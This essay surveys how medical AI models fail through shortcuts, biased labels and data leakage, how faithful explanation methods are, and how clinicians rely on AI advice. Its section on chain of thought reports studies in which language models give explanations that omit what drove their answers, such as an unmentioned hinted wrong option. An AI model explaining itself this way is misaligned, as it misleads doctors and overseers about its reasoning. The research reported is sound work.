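These edits show that a marker can change the model's output, but not how often it does. Broader evidence came from a generative network that the team trained to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The altered images reliably changed the classifiers' answers. The network altered markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease. The models may have used some real signs as well, though DeGrave and colleagues estimate that these account for a minority of the performance.

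Physics World reports the auditors' advice that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. That isn't enough on its own, because Zech's hospitals all did so and their pneumonia rates still differed almost thirtyfold. The rates also have to be similar, or the analysis has to compare patients within each hospital.

Developers can also try to train a model not to use a shortcut. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia model so that its output would not depend on the direction of the X-ray beam. The direction is a clue to illness because patients too sick to stand are usually X-rayed from the front. The model did better at an outside hospital than a standard model did. The method works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of and recorded. It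 also can't separate disease from the source of the images when the two match perfectly, as they did in the COVID-19 data.

### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a tube into the chest to drain the air. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in the NIH data already show a tube. A network could learn to detect tubes, which are much easier to find than a thin rim of air around the lung. It would pass a test at almost any hospital, because doctors everywhere use these tubes. But it might miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

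The best-known example of treatment misleading a model comes from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, which described earlier work on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A model trained on hospital records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for them, often sent them straight to intensive care, and so saved many of them. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

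The researchers caught the error because the model consisted of rules that people could read. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and it might have learned others that nobody would find.

The asthma pattern is useful for forecasting deaths under current care, but a doctor would be wrong to read it as the risk a patient would face without that care.

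### Race in X-rays

Radiologists know of no way to tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race as labels. They trained each network on one of three large collections of chest X-rays and tested it on the other two. The AUCs for identifying Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

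The team tested whether simpler information could explain this. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96. In most cases a network given one ninth of the picture did almost as well as one given all of it. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

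One result fits less well. When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal mix of diseases, its AUC was 0.75. Balancing the data may have required discarding many images, so the lower AUC could be due to a smaller training set as much as the loss of a clue.

Later work has identified some of the sources. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites evidence that a model can predict race from an X-ray's histogram, a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, which contains no anatomy. It also cites *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024), which found that technical settings such as the view contribute a great deal to such predictions. These findings suggest that part of the signal comes from how hospitals X-ray different patients. They do not establish how much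 of the signal remains once the settings are equal, or what the heavily filtered images still contain.

The answer may also vary with the type of scan. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex at new institutions but could not predict race well. The race predictions seemed to rely on known confounders that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can also learn race or ethnicity without images, from vital signs alone.

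None of this establishes that a diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to do so, but also that their study did not establish any new disparity. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases, froze it, and trained a small add-on to guess race from its embeddings. The add-on's AUC was 0.64 on new patients from the original dataset and 0.62 on an outside dataset. A network trained to detect disease therefore retains much less information about race than one trained to find it. They also cite work by Ben Glocker's group in which disease networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose had added little information about race.

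Sutariya and Petersen then tried to remove the information by preparing the images differently. These are the results on the outside dataset.

| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average gap in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
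| Local contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping, which reduced the information about race with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit is modest, and on the original dataset cropping did not change the AUC for race. Masking removed the most information about race but did not change the gap between groups, which is hard to explain if the network's ability to detect race was the main cause of the gap.

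### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A model that predicts its label perfectly can also fail if the label is a poor measure of what doctors care about. In 2019, Obermeyer, who later led the ECG study, and three colleagues examined an algorithm for managing the health of large groups of patients, which used cost as a stand-in for medical need. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because less money had been spent on them.

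Suppose a hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost exceeds $10,000 a year. Suppose also that each chronic illness adds $2,000 to yearly spending in one group of patients, but only $1,500 in another group with worse access to care. A patient in the first group qualifies with six illnesses, while one in the second needs seven. The model could predict every patient's cost exactly and still treat the groups unequally. It would also prove accurate in tests at other hospitals with the same difference in spending.

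Imaging labels have similar weaknesses. Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia rate arose partly because its labelling software counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network trained on those labels therefore learned, in part, to predict when radiologists would mention pneumonia without being sure of it. Measures of a model's success can also be flawed. Anastasio (2026) gives the example in *Beyond Algorithms* of networks that reconstruct medical images from raw scanner data. They can score very well on pixel-by-pixel similarity while suppressing features that a doctor needs for a diagnosis. He argues that the field rewards better scores on a fixed task much more than asking whether the task is the right one.

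### Data leakage

Obermeyer's ECG team kept all of a patient's tracings in the same part of their data. A short calculation shows what can happen otherwise. Imagine a network that knows nothing about disease but recognises any patient from its training data. It gives the known ill patients the top score, the known healthy ones the bottom score, and everyone else a random score in between. If a share s of the test patients also appeared in training, and nobody's diagnosis has changed, then

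AUC = 1 − ½(1 − s)²

When half the patients overlap, the AUC is 0.875, because the network ranks a pair correctly whenever it recognises either patient and ranks at random only in the quarter of pairs where it recognises neither.

Other leaks come from information recorded too late to be useful for prediction. For example, a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records might use orders for antibiotics. Doctors order these when they already suspect an infection, so the model's prediction would partly depend on their suspicion. It would score well on old records, but its warnings would often come too late to help. A chest tube on an X-ray is a similar leak, because doctors insert it after they have found the problem.

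In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage in many scientific fields, including medicine, and argued that it had made many published results too optimistic. They proposed that researchers fill in a standard sheet explaining why each known type of leakage is absent from their study. The sheet depends on the researchers' honesty and care, but it gives reviewers specific claims to check.

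### Whether foundation models have the same faults

Most of these audits tested networks built for one task, but there are reasons to expect the same faults in foundation models. In Zech's data, the hospital accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did. An embedding that captures most of the variation will therefore tend to encode which hospital an image came from. Many applications then start from the same embedding, and any of them could pick up the shortcut.

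*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) attributes much of the failure to produce usable COVID-19 imaging models to shortcuts, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help. Larger and more varied training data might weaken the link between hospital and disease, but adding hospitals would not remove a shortcut that they all share.

Direct evidence predates the current models. In 2023, Glocker's team compared a chest X-ray foundation model with their own reference model on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The foundation model's training data contained more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The foundation model consistently underperformed the reference model, and the features it used to detect disease differed significantly by sex and race. Sutariya and Petersen note that the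 racial differences were larger in the foundation model than in the single-disease model.

The more recent evidence is indirect. The drop in accuracy on outside data that Muneer and colleagues describe could come from shortcuts or from several other problems, and Sutariya and Petersen's 2026 experiment used an ordinary classifier rather than a foundation model. It is therefore uncertain how heavily the foundation models of 2026 rely on shortcuts, and a hospital considering one would have to test it for them.

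### Which checks expose which failures

| Failure | Checks that can expose it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut specific to some sites, such as a hospital's marker | External validation; testing within each hospital; a negative control with the lungs blanked out; swapping the marker | Review of labels |
| Shortcut present at every site, such as a chest tube | Testing untreated patients separately; editing out the tube | External validation |
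| Treatment that hides a risk, as with asthma | Changing the asthma entry and comparing the predictions; reviewing what the outcome represents | External validation |
| Race or sex standing in for disease | Subgroup testing among otherwise similar patients | Altering one part of an image |
| Label that measures the wrong thing | Review of labels; comparing subgroups on a second measure of health | External validation; altered inputs |
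| Same patients in training and test data | External validation; a negative control with shuffled labels | Subgroup testing |
| Information recorded after the diagnosis | Deleting the late entries; testing on records cut off at the time of prediction | External validation, if every hospital records it |

External validation is the most common of these checks, but it can expose a misleading signal only if that signal is less useful to the model at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can still recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals, so either could inflate accuracy there too. The hospitals that contribute data may also be too similar. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) cites a review of studies from 2015 to 2019 in which most of the data for imaging models came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and none from 34 other states.

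A drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. Trials and monitoring are also needed to find out whether a model stays accurate after a hospital starts using it.

Subgroup testing requires a record of which group each patient belongs to, and *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that most datasets lack this information. Differences between groups can also mislead. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models wrongly declared Black and female patients healthy more often than other patients. According to Sutariya and Petersen, such racial gaps tend to disappear after researchers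 account for differences in age, sex and disease. A gap is a reason to investigate, but equal accuracy across groups doesn't rule out a shortcut that affects them all alike.

A negative control, such as the placebo test in the ECG study, tests a model on a task it should be unable to do. Blanking out the lungs removes the evidence for pneumonia, so a network that still detects it must be using something else. This control misses any shortcut inside the lungs, including many chest tubes. Shuffling labels can reveal whether the training and test sets share patients if each patient keeps one label across all their images, because a network can then beat chance only by recognising people. Shuffling the labels image by image won't detect the overlap.

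*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to test datasets for shortcuts. Each "detective" network is built to detect one possible shortcut, and if it can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can't rule out shortcuts that no detective was built to detect.

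Altering a model's inputs can prove that it responds to a particular feature, but researchers have to suspect the feature first, often with help from a heat map. This method works poorly when the signal is spread out. Gichoya and colleagues found that removing any one patch of an X-ray had little effect on a model's prediction of the patient's race.

Of the five checks, only reviewing labels directly tests whether the model is predicting the right thing. It takes expert time, and reviewers can share the bias they are looking for. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in women, a second group of doctors reading the same charts may well agree with the first. Reviewing labels also doesn't detect shortcuts, since every pneumothorax label in a dataset could be correct while the network detects only tubes.

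To keep a model from relying on chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs, researchers need X-rays taken before the tube was inserted. They have to know how doctors treat a collapsed lung to think of collecting these images. Data from more hospitals and better labels would not fix this problem.

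## Whether explanation methods report what a model did

To catch a network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, people need to know which parts of the image it responds to. Developers offer post-hoc explanations for this purpose. How much to rely on an explanation depends on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it shows what determined the output. An unfaithful explanation can do harm. For example, a heat map centred on the lung would reassure a doctor about a network that relied on the tube.

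### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is the most common explanation technique in medical imaging, according to *Clinically Aware Learning*, a 2026 study of breast-image classifiers. It uses the last layer of the network that still preserves the layout of the picture. This layer holds a stack of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM turns the grids into a map in three steps:

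1. For every cell in a grid, calculate how fast the disease score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. This rate is the gradient.
2. Average the gradients over the grid, which gives each pattern a single weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together, set negative values to zero and stretch the result over the original picture.

In symbols:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

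map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the disease score, Aₖ is the k-th grid, Aₖ(i, j) is one of its cells and Z is the number of cells. The first sum runs over the cells and the second over the grids.

The averaging in step 2 can make the map highlight cells that don't affect the score. Suppose a grid has two cells, both with a value of 2, and the score depends on the first (gradient 1) but not the second (gradient 0). The grid's weight is the average gradient, 0.5, so the map colours both cells equally, even though changing the second wouldn't change the score. This can happen unless the network averages each grid before its final calculation, which gives all the cells in a grid the same gradient.

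The maps are also coarse. A typical network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is much wider than a thin rim of air around a lung.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check of whether a heat map depends on the model. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so its maps should change. They also compared maps from networks trained on true labels and on shuffled ones. Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, another popular method, produced nearly the same picture whatever the parameters were, and its maps resembled the output of edge-detection software. But a misleading map can still pass this check, as the two-cell map above would, because random parameters would change the weight.

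In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues instead tested whether heat maps highlight what a radiologist would. They compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods located the conditions significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

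A poor score in this comparison may mean that the map inaccurately shows what the network used, or that the network used something a radiologist wouldn't mark. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube, an accurate map highlights the tube and scores badly against an outline of the escaped air. A method that shaded the edge of the lung on every X-ray would score better but reveal nothing about the network. Agreement with a radiologist is therefore evidence about the network only if someone has already shown that the map is accurate.

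### Shapley values

When the inputs are named quantities, such as age and blood pressure, an explanation can give each one a number. Shapley values divide the gap between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

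The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's prediction from only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction from adding input i to S. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk when it has no information about a patient, 14% from age alone, 12% from blood pressure alone, and 22% from both.

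| Order | Age adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 4 points | 8 points |
| Blood pressure first | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 5 points |

The two values add up to the 12 points that separate this patient from the average. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so software such as SHAP, the usual tool, often estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly.

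v(S) is the difficult part because most models can't run with an input missing. The software must fill the gap with values from other patients, and the choice of patients can change the answer. For example, a model might use only creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and predict a 30% risk if it is high and 10% if it is normal. Half of all patients have high creatinine, and exactly the same patients have high urea, another kidney measure. The average prediction is 20%, and we want to explain a prediction of 30%.

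If the software fills in creatinine only from patients with the same urea, urea alone yields a prediction of 30%. Creatinine and urea then get 5 points each, although the model never uses urea. If the software fills in creatinine from all patients, creatinine gets all 10 points, which accurately describes the calculation. But this approach runs the model on combinations that no real patient has, such as high urea with normal creatinine, and a complicated model may behave erratically on them.

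A Shapley value can accurately describe how a model made a prediction even when the model is wrong about the disease. Caruana's pneumonia model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so a Shapley value would correctly show that asthma had reduced a patient's predicted risk. A developer would see from this that the model was unsafe, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma might send the patient home.

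### Concepts

Radiologists describe scans in terms of findings, and concept-based explanations test whether a network responds to a particular finding. The best-known method is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018. Researchers collect pictures that show a concept and pictures that don't. The concept might be microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels of the retina. They run both sets through the network and find the direction in its embeddings that best separates them. Then, for each new picture, they calculate whether moving its embedding slightly in that direction would raise the disease score. The concept's score is the share of pictures for which it would.

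TCAV goes further than Goodfire's first test for methylation because it measures whether the output responds to the information, not only whether the embedding contains it. The result depends on the example pictures. If eyes with microaneurysms usually also have bleeding, the direction will mix the two, and the score may rise because of the bleeding. Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can test it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by extracting the features first, but someone then has to work out what the features mean.

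### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps before their answer, known as a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it can't serve as an explanation unless someone verifies it, even though it looks like the most complete explanation available, covering the whole path from symptoms to diagnosis in plain English. They used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, with manual checks in high-stakes fields. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the written steps as an account of how the model reached its answer.

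Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning faithful only if each step affects the answer, the answer depends on the steps, no important cause is missing, and the steps are logically sound. The last requirement is debatable, as they acknowledge, because a model could reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. In one of their examples, researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits, the method children learn at school.

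In the clearest medical test, researchers add something to the prompt that could change a model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, first as written and then with a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

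| Model | Chose the wrong option hinted at | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The three models had answered about nine in ten questions correctly without the hint, so the hint explains most of the wrong answers. ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's explanations contained medical arguments for the wrong option and usually did not mention the hint.

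Questions rarely contain an explicit hint, and a model may treat one as an instruction. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests using such hints can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, doctors give a model a similar hint when they paste in a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. Other weaknesses seem to have faded. In 2023, rearranging multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter misled older models, and their explanations did not mention it. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a version of this, it had almost no effect.

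Their other main result is harder to interpret. They had each model support its steps with exact quotations from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, and they conclude that most steps played no causal role. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who used all of them would also keep her answer if someone covered one.

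They also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, although the accuracy of all three models fell. Both can be true only because the first statement compares rates in two groups of very different sizes, the wrong answers and the correct ones. By a rough calculation from the published figures, removing a quotation made about 5% of ChatGPT-5's 92 correct answers wrong and corrected about a third of its eight wrong ones, so it lost four or five correct answers and gained two or three.

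### Editing the patient and rereading the reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a larger audit of 14 models, most of them small and with parameters anyone can download. They changed a clinically meaningful detail in an exam question, such as the patient's age or sex, whether a symptom was present, or whether a condition was acute or chronic. Then they recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning still discussed the acute form, and it gave the same answer.

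The results below cover the 11 models whose reasoning the team recorded. Two of the four figures follow from the others by subtraction.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues use the 72.9% as their main measure of failure. It shows that the models often disregard details a careful doctor would at least note, but it is weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning. If a model ignored the patient's age, reasoning that leaves out the age accurately describes what the model did. Keeping the same answer was also usually acceptable, since two clinicians who reread 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

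The right-hand column is more informative. The models always chose the most probable next word, so when the answer changed, the edit must have caused it. In about 85% of those cases (16.6 out of 19.5), the reasoning didn't mention the edit. Two models, Meditron-7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, contributed a large share of these cases, so the figure may be lower for a typical model.

Xu's team also cut the models' written reasoning short, or deleted or altered steps, and had the models continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered the questions without written reasoning, and they typically did just as well. Xu's team calls such reasoning decorative, meaning that it did not produce the answer. It can still be a correct argument for the answer, and a doctor can check it as she would check a textbook.

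All of this concerns multiple-choice questions that the models could often answer straight away. On a harder problem, a model may need its written steps as a person needs scratch paper, in which case the steps help determine the answer. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an opinion page from Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes reasoning a model has to write to solve a problem from reasoning it writes without needing to. Barez and colleagues accept much of this and recommend testing faithfulness task by task. They add that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete, because it may reveal a bad plan.

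So the exam results don't transfer directly to a long analysis, such as the reanalysis of unsolved genomes, where the model may well need its written steps. Even a model that needs its steps can leave out something that influenced its answer, and only a test with a known cause would reveal the omission.

### Interpretable models and what they cost

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. She wrote that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched its model perfectly would be the same calculation, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is among the other 10%.

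One reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it leaves things out. Barez and colleagues cite the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argues that an idealised description can give real understanding of a model, just as idealised theories do in science. This seems right for someone who wants to know how a model behaves in general, but it doesn't help the doctor in Rudin's example, because the description may leave out the detail that decided her patient's score.

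Rudin's proposal is attractive only if interpretable models are not much less accurate than uninterpretable ones. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities. She argues that when many different models fit such data about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple.

The evidence from tabular records mostly supports her. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning performed no better on average. In Caruana's 2015 paper, his team replaced the black box with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as the best opaque methods they tried, and doctors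 could see the asthma curve and correct it.

A more recent test used flow cytometry, which measures markers on thousands of individual blood cells. *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun et al., 2026) evaluated a system that follows the diagnostic levels doctors use and reports its confidence in each result. On 19,493 blood samples, it performed about as well as a deep learning system while needing roughly a hundredth of the training samples. It outperformed the deep learning system on cases where its reported confidence was high. Most models do better on the cases where they are most confident, so that comparison is fair only if both systems were scored on the same cases. The study also used retrospective data.

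Images are harder because a single pixel has no medical meaning, so even a short formula made of pixels would be unreadable. Some networks are designed to produce a map of the evidence first, then add up the map's values to get the score. Because the score is computed from the map, the map accurately shows where the network found evidence, but it doesn't show what the network found there.

HealthITAnalytics' *Deep learning tool targets ‘black box’ AI problem in medical imaging* describes an interpretable network that matched black box models on three tasks, with accuracies of 77.8% on mammograms, 99.1% on retinal scans and 83% on chest X-rays. However, the mammograms were simulated, and a task on which models reach 99% leaves little room for them to differ. The slurred ECG stroke predicted sudden death much worse than the full network, but it was a rough proxy and not a model built for accuracy,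 so the gap probably overstates how much accuracy a good interpretable model would lose.

Language models are further from Rudin's ideal. Barez and colleagues describe experimental language models with far fewer connections, which make small circuits easier for researchers to trace. These models would need much larger networks to match an ordinary model's ability, and that is impractical for now.

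### Class-association manifold learning

Cai Yunpeng's group at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT) claims that its method, class-association manifold learning, explains image models with almost no loss. The group published the method in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. cancer.fr's *Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract, which says the method preserves "near-perfect diagnostic accuracy".

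The group's earlier work, including *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2023), set out the basic idea. An encoder splits each image into two codes. One is meant to hold everything relevant to the diagnosis, and the other holds what is particular to the person. A decoder rebuilds the image from both. Changing only the diagnostic code produces a picture of the same patient with more or less disease, much as Obermeyer's team morphed heartbeats. Plotting the codes shows where the boundary between diagnoses lies.

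SIAT's *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models* (2026), the developers' own announcement, reports tests on retinal photographs and scans, chest X-rays, brain MRI, ECGs and gene activity. The diagnostic code needed only eight numbers, and accuracy fell by about 1% to 3%. The patterns matched established medical knowledge, and experts who didn't know which method had produced each explanation preferred the new method's by a large margin.

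The accuracy figure measures how well eight numbers stand in for the full network. It doesn't mean that an interpretable model has replaced the black box. A two-point loss means that at least 2% of patients get a different decision from the eight numbers than from the network. The share is probably higher, because some changes will correct the network's errors and offset part of the loss. For all these patients, the explanation describes a decision the network did not make. The eight numbers also have no names, so a person must look at the altered pictures and judge what changed.

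Expert preference and agreement with medical knowledge, like agreement with radiologists' outlines, show only that an explanation is plausible. The group's *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (2024) says that the code captures features of the dataset associated with each class, and also that it closely imitates the classifier. But a feature can be associated with a class without the classifier using it. For example, if patients with collapsed lungs usually have chest tubes, tubes are associated with the class whether or not a particular network relies on them.

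Feeding the altered pictures back to the network would show whether its answer changes, but if a picture gains both a tube and a collapsed lung, the test wouldn't show which one changed the answer. A more demanding test would use two equally accurate networks, one trained to rely on a planted marker, and check whether the method can tell them apart. SIAT's announcement reports no test of this kind.

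### Finding a hypothesis and treating a patient

A researcher can use an explanation without establishing whether it is faithful. The guesses from heat maps that Delavari's group later ruled out by measurement took some time but misled nobody. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, a 2026 review, describes a model that predicts whether melanoma patients will respond to immunotherapy. Shapley values attributed its predictions to the immune cells and other tissue around the tumour, and to measures of the tumour's mutations. Cancer researchers can measure both in other patients and test them in the laboratory. If the values had identified the wrong input, as with urea above, those experiments could expose the mistake. This approach works only if explanations are right often enough to be worth following up and researchers don't treat them as evidence.

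A clinician with one patient usually has no second sample in which to test the explanation. He can't tell from a plausible heat map whether the network used the highlighted region or whether the prediction is right. But he can sometimes check an input. If a Shapley value shows that a high potassium reading contributed most to the risk score, and the laboratory notes that blood cells burst in the tube, which falsely raises potassium, he has good reason to repeat the test before acting.

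With a language model, he can also test the explanation by changing the question. If a referral letter suggested a pulmonary embolism and the model gives the same diagnosis, its explanation may look the same whether it based the diagnosis on the symptoms or repeated the letter's suggestion. Deleting the suggestion and asking again, preferably several times, takes a few minutes and is a better check than rereading the explanation.

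## Experiments on how clinicians use AI advice

Checking an AI's output takes time, and a busy clinician may skip it. Researchers measure how often people catch wrong outputs by running reader studies, in which participants diagnose cases with and without AI advice. The researchers already know the correct diagnoses. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because a study with only correct advice can't measure whether participants catch errors. Researchers may make up the wrong advice, build a model with a known bias, choose a set of cases on which a real model makes a fixed number of errors, or leave in whatever errors the model makes.

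Average accuracy doesn't show how people use the advice, since anyone who copied every answer from a more accurate AI would improve. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that use only the cases in which the advice could change the result for better or worse:

AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers for which the advice was right

Self-reliance = right first answers kept / right first answers for which the advice was wrong

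Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so both rates should be close to 100%. Someone who always follows the AI accepts 100% of right advice and rejects 0% of wrong advice. Someone who follows it in a random 60% of disagreements scores 60% and 40%. In both cases the rates add up to 100%, so a higher sum means the person can, to some extent, tell good advice from bad. Low self-reliance (a low rate of rejecting wrong advice) is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it.

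### Invented advice and biased models

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
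|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. Some of the radiologists would have chosen the wrong category without the advice, but they did not rate the images that way, so we can't calculate either reliance rate.

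Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it included a heat map as an explanation. A deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

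The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so a careful reader could have noticed that something was wrong. With the maps, the loss was still 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point difference from the loss without them could easily be due to chance. Most clinicians apparently did not recognise the fault or did not act on it.

### Physicians who could read the sources

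Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw AI advice, as both rates require, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a language-model system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer, each physician read CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. CORA generated the mistakes in its answers itself, and the invitations did not mention that there would be mistakes.

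Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, and only one physician did worse with CORA. Readers can work out the full breakdown from the published counts by subtraction.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

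AI reliance was therefore 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and self-reliance was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. The two rates add up to about 129%, above the 100% expected if the physicians couldn't tell good advice from bad, so they had some ability to do so. But they would have scored higher by copying CORA every time, since it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If they had followed it only when it was right, they would have scored 94.0%.

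The table also shows six physicians' answers that changed from right to wrong even though CORA agreed with the first answer. Bad advice can't explain those changes. People sometimes change their minds when asked twice, and the study had no group that reconsidered without CORA.

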